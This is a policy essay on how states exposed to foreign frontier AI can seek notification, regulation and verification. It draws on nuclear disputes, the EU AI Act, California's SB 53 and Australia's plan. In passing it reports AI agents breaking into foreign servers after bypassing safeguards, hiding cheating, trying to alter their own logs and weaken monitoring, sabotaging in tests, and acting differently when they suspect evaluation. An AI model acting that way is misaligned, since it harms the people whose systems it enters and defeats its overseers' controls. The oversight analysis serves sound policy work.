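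In *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that Austria discriminated against the Czech operator by not giving its licence the same effect as an Austrian one. The province could therefore no longer have the plant closed, although a landowner could still seek compensation. The law article *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* identifies the underlying issue as who has the final say on the level of protection from radiation. The court favoured the country that licensed the plant, and it could reasonably trust that country's licence because both states were bound by common European rules on radiation.

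Austria had even less success against Hinkley Point C, a plant still under construction in south-west England, about 1,000 kilometres away. Austria asked the EU courts to annul the European Commission's approval of British subsidies for the plant. It lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020, when the European Court of Justice confirmed that each member state may choose nuclear power and subsidise it.

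Britain did not notify other countries about its Hinkley Point C nuclear plant because it thought significant harm abroad was unlikely. In 2016 the committee that monitors the Espoo Convention concluded that Britain should have notified them, since it could not rule out serious harm abroad from a major accident. Britain afterwards offered other states a consultation, but it had already decided to build the plant.

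### Ostrovets and Barsebäck

Belarus built its first nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, with a Russian design and loan. Lithuania complained under the Espoo Convention in 2011, and in 2014 the convention's member states found that Belarus had not fully complied with its duties. In 2019, when the plant was nearly finished, they found that Belarus had also failed to explain properly why it chose Ostrovets over other sites. Belarus let European experts visit in 2018 to review its safety tests, but it started the first reactor in November 2020 and the second in 2023. Lithuania stopped buying Belarusian electricity when the first reactor started, which reduced the plant's market but did not close the plant.

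Denmark's main target was the Swedish plant at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. Danish governments spent years asking for its closure, and Sweden shut one reactor in 1999 and the other in 2005. But Swedish voters had supported a gradual end to nuclear power in a 1980 referendum, and parliament passed a law in 1997 that allowed the government to close reactors. When the owner challenged the first closure, Sweden's highest administrative court accepted the plant's position near large cities as a reason to start there. Denmark's exposure therefore probably helped determine which plant closed first, but the decision to close plants came from Swedish politics. Swedish taxpayers compensated the owner, and Sweden kept most of its other reactors running.

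### What gave neighbours leverage

The table shows how far the neighbours got towards a veto.

| Dispute | Information and checks | Attempt to stop the plant | What happened to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland and the MOX plant | Early notification, monitoring data, site visits | Refused by ITLOS | Closed in 2011 after losing its customers |
| Austria and Temelín | Hotline, expert talks, agreed safety measures | Failed in court | Running |
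| Austria and Hinkley Point C | Consultation after the decision | Challenge to subsidies failed | Under construction |
| Lithuania and Ostrovets | Incomplete consultation, a visit by European experts | Belarus went ahead despite two adverse findings | Running |
| Denmark and Barsebäck | Regular contact between Nordic governments | Sweden closed it by its own decision | Closed in 1999 and 2005 |

None of the four neighbours had a right to close a foreign plant. Ireland could bring a case because Britain had accepted compulsory arbitration under the law of the sea, and this seems to have made Britain more willing to cooperate. Austria had a vote that the Czech government needed. Denmark had allies among Swedish voters. Lithuania had good legal arguments, but Belarus needed little from it, and Russia was paying for the plant.

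The EU as a whole had more influence than any single neighbour. It made Lithuania close its Soviet-built plant at Ignalina as a condition of membership, and it obtained similar closures in Slovakia and Bulgaria. These governments gave up working power stations because they valued membership more. The EU also paid a large part of the cost of dismantling the reactors.

Exposed states have no comparable offer to make to the United States or China. The nearest equivalent is that a few of them control parts of the chip supply chain, but they have not used this control to demand safety measures. A state without such control could learn from Denmark and look for allies inside the leading state. American voters and safety campaigners can press for testing laws that would also protect people abroad, without any foreign government having to claim a right to oversee an American company.

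### How well the comparison fits AI

The location of a nuclear plant is known, and a neighbour can measure a release for itself. Sweden detected Chernobyl within two days. Australia did not detect OpenAI's agent, and an intrusion does not by itself identify the laboratory responsible. An exposed state may therefore have no evidence of its own, which weakens its position in a dispute. Early notification is also more valuable than it is for nuclear accidents, because a country that cannot detect the harm depends on the other side to report it.

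Radiation from an accident is usually worst near the plant, so a country that builds one puts its own people at risk. In the hypothetical project described earlier, tests that cost the builder 3 units would save the world 40, so the builder has a selfish reason to run them only if it bears more than 7.5% of the loss. A builder that bore 4% would have no such reason, while one that bore half would save 20 units and run the tests without pressure from abroad. Outsiders therefore have more reason to intervene over AI than over most nuclear plants, provided that the harm from AI is spread as widely as in the 4% case.

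Consultation is harder for AI than for nuclear plants. A government planning a nuclear plant can identify a few neighbours and invite their comments, but a worldwide loss of control over AI would affect every country. The Espoo Convention excludes effects that are "exclusively of a global nature", so an AI treaty based on it would cover an attack on one country's hospitals more easily than a worldwide catastrophe. The early notification treaty is a better model because the IAEA can pass one report to many governments.

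Engineers understand nuclear reactors far better than anyone understands advanced AI agents. In the MOX case, lawyers could argue about measured quantities of radioactive waste, and Ireland's case suffered because the quantities were small. Nobody has comparable figures for a loss of control of AI. An exposed state that asked a court to halt a model while a case was pending would probably fail, since it would have to show an urgent risk of serious or irreparable harm. It would have a better chance of getting an order to share information, because ITLOS issued one on grounds of prudence while the size of the risk was still in dispute. The Hinkley Point finding would also help, because if a government must notify its neighbours of a severe accident that is unlikely but possible, it can't easily justify withholding notice on the grounds that the exact probability is unknown.

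Nuclear treaties also depend on licensing. The Espoo Convention applies to projects that need a decision from a public authority, so that neighbours can comment before the authority decides. If AI training or internal deployment needs no licence, foreigners have no official decision to comment on and may have no safety file to receive, which is a serious gap in an AI claim. However, licensing can also work against neighbours. Upper Austria lost its case because the Czech state had authorised Temelín. An AI company whose agent broke into a foreign server could not rely on a licence in the same way, although it would have other defences.

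Britain relied on a 1993 environmental statement when it authorised the MOX plant in 2001, and Ireland complained that the statement was out of date. A similar document for an AI model might be out of date within months. Governments could deal with this by agreeing on standing rules for whole classes of models instead of consulting on each one.

The greatest weakness is that no exposed state has a treaty on AI equivalent to those the nuclear neighbours used. Ireland could start its cases without asking Britain's permission because Britain had already agreed to arbitration, and Lithuania could complain because Belarus had joined the Espoo Convention. States may also find an AI treaty harder to negotiate than the nuclear ones. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them could either cause an accident or be harmed by another country's. Only two countries build frontier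 AI, so they have less to gain from promising to warn everyone else. The early notification treaty also followed a disaster that had contaminated much of Europe, and the AI intrusions of 2026 did no comparable damage.

The United States and China have both joined the early notification treaty and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They have already accepted that a government should warn foreigners about an accident at a company it regulates, and that other governments may question its safety record. Neither has joined the Espoo Convention, so they have not accepted a general duty to consult other states before building. An exposed state could reasonably ask them to extend to AI what they already do for reactors.

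Secrecy need not stop a country from sharing safety information with its neighbours. Sellafield held plutonium that terrorists or hostile governments would want to steal, and its operator had commercial secrets to protect. Britain still let Irish scientists and police visit, and gave Ireland direct access to monitoring data. It withheld the most sensitive security details, and Ireland offered to treat much of what it requested as confidential. A leading state could set similar limits on what it tells foreign governments about AI and still warn them when an AI agent enters their computers.

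## Why market rules miss models that are never released

A state with enough customers can use market-access rules to bind foreign companies without a treaty, because a company that breaks the rules risks a fine or the loss of that market. The European Union, with about 450 million people, has made the most use of this power over AI. Developers usually find it cheaper to train one model for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, so a test the EU requires may also protect people elsewhere. Lawyers call this spread of EU standards beyond Europe the Brussels effect.

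Although a company can't easily sell different versions of a model in different markets, it can easily confine internal use to one country. It can run a research agent in California without selling it or giving European staff access, but the agent can still break into a server in Denmark.

The models that developers keep to themselves are often their most capable. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and the research group METR reported in May 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers may give an internal system access to their code and computing power and use it to build its successors. A misaligned system could then undermine the controls on those successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed, though nobody has yet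 observed this.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, or put AI systems into service in the EU. A system is a model combined with other components, such as tools and an interface, so an agent is a system. As *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains, a company places a product on the market when it first makes the product available there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user for the first time, or for its "own use in the Union".

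Frontier developers' heaviest duties under the Act apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary but is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

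The Code applies well before release. As Pistillo notes, signatories promise to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and to continue developing or using the model only if they find the risk acceptable. Each company makes that judgement itself, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

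Two exclusions in article 2 of the EU AI Act limit its scope. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company releases a model or puts a system into service.

### Whether internal use counts

The argument for covering internal deployment starts from the phrase "own use in the Union". If OpenAI's staff in Dublin use an internal agent, OpenAI has arguably put that agent into service in the EU. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, and article 2 covers models only when a company places them on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, could bring internal models under these duties, because it treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service.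 Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "market", and adds that the opposite reading would oddly cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the strongest general ones.

Opponents can reply that people don't ordinarily describe a tool kept inside a company as on the market. The legislators applied the term "putting into service" to systems but not to models. Their definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under recital 97 itself, the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

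Both sides therefore rely on recital 97, but it gives either side only weak support, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them. The recital's exception for internal processes is also hard to apply to an AI agent. If a company's agent broke into a hospital's records, it would affect patients' rights, so the company could hardly call that use purely internal. But the company might learn this only after the break-in, and a duty to assess risk has to apply before then.

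Even the more generous reading requires some use in the EU, so the protection of a Danish hospital could depend on whether an employee in Dublin had access to the model. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, and a lawyer might argue that commands sent to a Danish server count as such output. However, recital 22 refers to output that the company intends for use in the EU, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to break in anywhere.

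The exemption for science is narrower than it may look. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research may run at full production scale. By analogy, article 2(6) would exempt a model that researchers deliberately corrupt to study misalignment, but not one that helps build the company's next product. Pistillo concedes that scale is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but used for scientific research. The degree of control is a better guide here, and an agent loose on the open internet is not under controlled conditions.

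### One model from training to release

Suppose a Californian company trains a frontier model, uses it internally for three months, supplies it to a few security firms and then sells it worldwide. The table shows how the AI Act would apply to that model at each stage, and how it would apply to the Medicare agent if the portal had been Danish.

| Stage | Model that the company later sells in Europe | The Medicare agent |
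|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission that the model will pass the threshold; risk assessment under the Code | Probably exempt as development before release |
| Internal use | Risk assessment continues under the Code | Disputed if staff in the EU used the agent, probably exempt if they did not |
| Limited release | Full duties once a customer in the EU receives the model | OpenAI described the model as internal only |
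| General release | Full duties, including incident reports | OpenAI described the model as internal only |

Much of the middle column depends on the company planning a European release. Such a company has to show the Commission that it assessed the model's risks, which gives it a reason to assess them during training and internal use. A company with no such plan has no comparable reason. If it supplied the model only to American security firms, it would not have placed the model on the European market, even though those firms might use it on networks around the world.

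The Medicare agent is hard to assign to a stage. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a prototype that bypassed safeguards during training, in which case article 2(8) seems to exempt it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Although the agent acted on a foreign government's website, OpenAI was not running a trial of that kind.

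The Commission has a better argument if the agent came from the same large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, as a model on sale in Europe. Its July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one such run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI's duty to assess the risks of the model on sale would arguably extend to the agent. Confirming that the two came from the same run would require OpenAI's records.

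Even if the rules had applied, OpenAI might not have reported the incident. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the agent caused none of these. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days of learning of them, but OpenAI could have argued that reading a portal's internal program files was not a serious breach.

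### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is already testing how far the Act extends. In October 2026 its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the EU's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and the three outside organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organisation based in the EU.

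In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

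Lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The answer may differ between the two companies. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to a research model that it never released, so article 2(8), which exempts only testing before release, is a serious defence unless that model shares a pre-training run with a product. If any of the Claude models was already on sale in Europe when Anthropic tested it, Anthropic could not rely on the exemption for that test.

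Both companies can also point out that the intrusions they disclosed in July took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, although the duties had been in force for a year by then. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on what the companies have done since that date. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, so the inquiry could give it better information even if the intrusions fall outside the Act.

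A state outside the EU has no right to see those answers. But article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Australia or Kenya could ask for such an arrangement without Washington's agreement.

### Laws in the places where companies develop AI

A government that regulates a laboratory directly can apply its rules even if the laboratory never sells a model. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. Unlike the AI Act, the law covers internal use explicitly, as Pistillo points out. Developers must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

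The definition of catastrophic risk helps people abroad because it counts deaths and damage wherever they occur. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. A Californian company must therefore consider whether an agent it uses internally could disable hospitals in Kenya.

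The law does very little about smaller incidents. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but most categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, so the Medicare intrusion would not qualify. The Hugging Face agents come closer to qualifying, because they tried to hide their cheating and the law also covers some deception of a developer's controls. The state may share incident reports with the federal government and other Californian authorities, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that could be fined hundreds of millions of euros in Europe.

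China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, have much the same gap as the EU's. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt generative AI that companies develop or use without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory could run an agent internally, or sell one only abroad, without these rules applying.

### Australia's conditions on the company

Australia did not sign the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, but Albanese announced binding domestic rules a day later. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. Those incidents would include "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News. According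 to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, a new regulator would enforce the rules with help from Australia's AI Safety Institute, and companies would have to publish their safety frameworks.

The plan regulates companies that want to do business in Australia, not only the products they sell there. Because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians, Australia could require OpenAI to contain and report on an agent that no Australian can buy. This would close most of the gap in the AI Act.

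None of it is law yet. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare case, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, and creates no duty to report or start date. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027. The government also hasn't decided how large the fines will be.

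The drafters will have to define what it means to operate in Australia. If the test is having an office there, a company could close its office and keep serving Australians over the internet, so the number of Australian customers would be a safer test. The government might also use its control over where companies build. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Charlton, Albanese and Ayres promise wider standards that build on the government's expectations for data centres. These could give the government some leverage over a developer that wants Australian land and electricity more than Australian customers.

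A reporting deadline would have only partly helped in the Medicare case. Under a three-day limit, OpenAI would have had to warn Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did, but it would not have discovered the intrusion any sooner. For earlier discovery, Australia would need to require companies to monitor their agents during training. The planned security controls could include this requirement.

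The four sets of rules treat a model that stays inside the company very differently.

| Law or plan | What brings a company under it | Model in internal use only | Who gets the incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Release in the EU, or use there | Disputed | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model and earning over $500 million a year | Covered for catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services |
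| China's 2023 measures | A public service in mainland China | Exempt | Chinese authorities, for public services |
| Australia's plan | Operating in Australia | Apparently covered | The Australian government |

### Whether such conditions would hold

Governments have attached conditions to whole companies before. Since 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States has generally had to show that its home supervisor oversees its business worldwide. The US government can therefore hardly object in principle if a foreign regulator asks what OpenAI does in California.

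A leading state could still object in practice. In 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for emissions from flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. The EU's highest court had upheld the charge, but China told its airlines not to pay without government permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American carriers from complying. The EU then suspended the charge for flights between Europe and the rest of the world but kept it for flights within Europe. The two leading states had defeated a rule about conduct abroad, even though the EU's market is far larger than Australia's. A duty to report break-ins is more likely to last, because it is much cheaper to obey than an emissions charge and harder to oppose in public.

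A regulator's last resort is to bar a company from its market, and that threat is only as strong as the profit the company would lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 2 units a year in Australia and 20 in the EU, and that safety checks on its internal models would cost 5. The developer would do better to leave Australia if only Australia required the checks, but it would comply if the EU required them. Having paid for the European checks, it would have no reason to leave Australia over an identical rule, though a different Australian rule that cost another 5 might still drive it out. Australia therefore has much to gain from copying European standards or accepting European test results. Even together, however, the two markets could not force the developer to abandon a project worth 100.

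Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it, because its hospitals would lose defensive models and still be exposed to the company's agents. The regulator would lose its leverage over the company, which would no longer earn anything in the country.

Liability can work without the threat of exclusion from a market, but Europe's newest liability rules have the same limit as the AI Act. The revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for damage from defective software even if nobody proves they were at fault. It covers only products placed on the EU market or put into service there after 9 December 2026. An agent that a company uses only in California meets neither condition. The directive also compensates only individuals, so an agency like Services Australia could not claim under it.

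A state could instead make whoever runs an agent liable for any unauthorised access to computers on its territory, whether or not the company sells anything there. If the company has customers in the country, a court could collect what it owes from its local earnings. Because victims may never discover an intrusion, the law would have to make reporting one less expensive than concealing it. Suppose a company finds an intrusion in its records that the victim otherwise has a 10% chance of discovering. If every intrusion costs the company 1 unit, reporting costs 1 and silence costs 0.1 on average, so the company does better to keep quiet. If the penalty for a concealed intrusion is 20, silence costs 2 on average and reporting is cheaper. The company might still avoid searching its records, unless the law punished that as well.

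Kenya's market is too small for it to do much of this alone, but it would benefit from other states' rules. If Australia made OpenAI contain its research agents properly, Kenyan servers would be safer too, because the company would be containing the same agents. A duty to notify would not help Kenya in the same way. Under the Australian plan, OpenAI would have to warn the Australian government about an incident, but the Kenyan government would learn of it only if OpenAI or Australia chose to share the warning.

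## What an outside state could verify about a foreign model

A government that receives a test result or an incident report from a foreign company has to decide whether to believe it. If the United States or China agreed to let outsiders check, what an exposed state could learn would depend on how much access its experts had to the model, the company's records and its computers.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Secrets at risk |
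|---|---|---|---|
| Published system cards | What the company has put on record | Whether the account is true and complete | Only what the company chose to publish |
| Tests of a released model | Dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Anything about models the company keeps to itself | Very few |
| Tests before release | The same, but early enough to prepare | How the model behaves when it suspects no test | Unreleased abilities and the model's written reasoning |
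| Internal models and incident logs | What agents did, and when the company found out | Incidents that the company's search missed | Research projects and unfixed weaknesses in other people's systems |
| Inspectors on site | Whether isolation, logging and security work as described | Whether the model is safe | Training methods, possibly model weights |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | How much computing a developer uses, and roughly for what | What the resulting model is like | The size and timing of training runs |

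### Documents and released models

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Some developers also publish separate risk reports. In the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series, Anthropic removed some text because it might help people misuse the model and some because it was commercially sensitive. Both are fair reasons, but an outside government cannot tell which one applies to a given deletion, or whether the missing text would change its assessment of the model.

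An outsider can sometimes review a fuller version of a company's risk report than the public sees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the research group METR, assessed Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if a company vetoed a critical review, a foreign government might never learn that it existed. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

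Any government that can buy access to a released model can test it. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails or takes longer to break than before, but they can't show that it is unbreakable.

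Testers can also examine and change the internal workings of an open-weight model. A Norwegian institute could therefore study a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed American one. It would still learn nothing about the Chinese company's unreleased models.

### Britain's tests of American models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models before release only because leading laboratories voluntarily let it (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In its first two years, it studied the abilities of more than 30 frontier systems in fields such as cyber operations, chemistry and biology. AISI also tests models after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

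The institute has also tested models for misalignment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four American models in simulations as research assistants at a frontier laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. The testers could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so the evidence for GPT-5 is weaker.

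Later tests by AISI were less reassuring. Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was more likely to give answers that misrepresented its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not seem to show these behaviours. Such a comparison can help a government choose a model for its hospitals, even if nobody knows how often these models would cause trouble in real use.

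In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) temporarily lost access to some new American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). AISI did test OpenAI's Astra at about the same time. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request covered the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

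An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Caution is reasonable with models that find weaknesses in software, because each additional holder could leak them. But the companies launched the models before British experts had examined them, so Britain was exposed to models it had not tested. For those weeks Britain, which has more experience testing foreign models than any other exposed state, had to rely on company documents and whatever it could learn from the public versions.

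The US government reversed its request in October, according to the Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so at least some access has resumed. Britain had no legal means to restore access and would have none if the US government changed its position again.

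Other exposed states may find it easier to use British results than to build their own institute. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on making advanced AI safe. But the institute presumably has to protect what companies tell it in confidence, so it may withhold some findings, and its partners couldn't check those.

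Testing also carries risks. After its July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until around 1 October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A government that wants to copy the institute would need its stricter security as well as its experts.

### The international network

The founding *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes its members as technical organisations that advance the science of AI safety. The network is not an inspectorate. Its ten listed members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission (through its AI office), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China.

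The group later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety". AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing.

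Members have tested models together, including in a study led by Singapore, Japan and Britain of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Kenya, South Korea, Canada, France and the EU took part, and Australia contributed (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). This matters to exposed states because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and an American developer may have less reason to check.

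In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on automated tests that covers matters such as defining what a test is for and choosing suitable evaluations. NIST, the American government's standards agency, takes part in this work and has announced the network's conclusions on its site, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Shared methods would let Kenyan officials judge whether a British or American test was good, but would not give Kenya a model to test or the right to demand one.

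### Internal models, logs and inspectors

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model, so tests of OpenAI's products could have missed it. To check such a model, outsiders would need access to it before the company gave it tools and a connection, or to the records of what it did afterwards.

A developer's records can reveal a great deal if someone searches them properly. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, Anthropic found an intrusion that its first scan had missed. The first stage of the wider search that followed selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed them, so Anthropic was relying on its own model to check its models.

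An exposed state could not read nine million transcripts either, but it could test the company's tools for searching them. Its experts might plant 100 invented intrusions in a copy of the records and count how many the tools found. If the tools found 95, they would probably miss about one in twenty similar cases, though a capable agent might hide a real intrusion better than the experts hid theirs.

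A single known intrusion is much easier to check, because the victim has some of the evidence. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's log of the agent's commands with the records on its own server. If the times and commands matched, the agency would have good reason to trust that part of OpenAI's account, without learning how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would have to remove anything from the log that revealed weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

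Agents may also interfere with the records. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter logs of their own activity and weaken monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their written reasoning. Outsiders would therefore want to confirm that logs are stored where the agents cannot change them.

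Inspectors on site could check this. They could also confirm that a test network has no route to the internet, a check that would have exposed the configuration error behind Anthropic's intrusions. To verify that a company was using the same model an institute had tested, they could compare fingerprints, short codes computed from all of a model's parameters, without copying the model. Altering a single parameter would change the code. Inspectors would also have to record the model's tools and permissions, because the same model is more dangerous with a web browser and stolen passwords. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord could do similar work, but exposed states would need to see their findings.

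Inspectors can examine only the models and buildings they know about. A company or government that wanted to cheat could run another model somewhere else.

### Counting computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is designed to find such hidden projects, not to check whether a model is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the proposed limit.

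To enforce these limits, members would first locate existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and could demand to inspect suspected sites. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities and would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips might later reduce the need for inspections, but they still have to be developed.

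A rough calculation shows why the limit of 16 chips could work. An H100 performs around 10^15 calculations a second at about half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24. A developer who wanted to perform 10^26 calculations in 100 days would need nearly 12,000 chips, which would draw about eight megawatts before cooling and be hard to hide from a government that watches chip sales and power lines. The lower threshold of 10^22 is harder to enforce, because 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in about a week. A developer might also evade the limit by linking many small groups of chips over the internet.

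Inspectors can count chips, estimate how many calculations a training run used, and compare the estimate with a limit. Nobody has an equivalent measure of safety, which depends on what a model would do in situations that no tester has tried. Two rival governments could agree that a training run had exceeded 10^24 calculations and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

But a limit on computing doesn't cover every danger. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so the draft agreement would also restrict some research. Inspectors would have to verify those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much less reliable than counting chips. The agreement also wouldn't have prevented the Medicare intrusion once OpenAI had trained the agent, because running an existing model would normally be a permitted use of the chips.

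Exposed states might do little of the checking themselves. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. This would give an exposed state such as Kenya some protection, since each rival would have a strong reason to catch the other cheating. Kenya would be less protected if the two agreed to overlook something that endangered only third countries.

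According to the draft, verification might leak sensitive information. Monitors could learn when a developer was training a large model and perhaps something about the model's design. A leading state that rejected the ban could still accept a much smaller version of the scheme, in which monitors only confirmed that a company had declared all its large training runs.

### Models that suspect a test

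Even with perfect access to a model, an outside state would still face the main scientific problem, which is that a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use. Models often suspect they are being tested. In AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the institute's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

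A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the company's audit transcripts, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema finds Anthropic's wording confusing and says the company hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An outside government needs that estimate to decide how far to trust a passed test.

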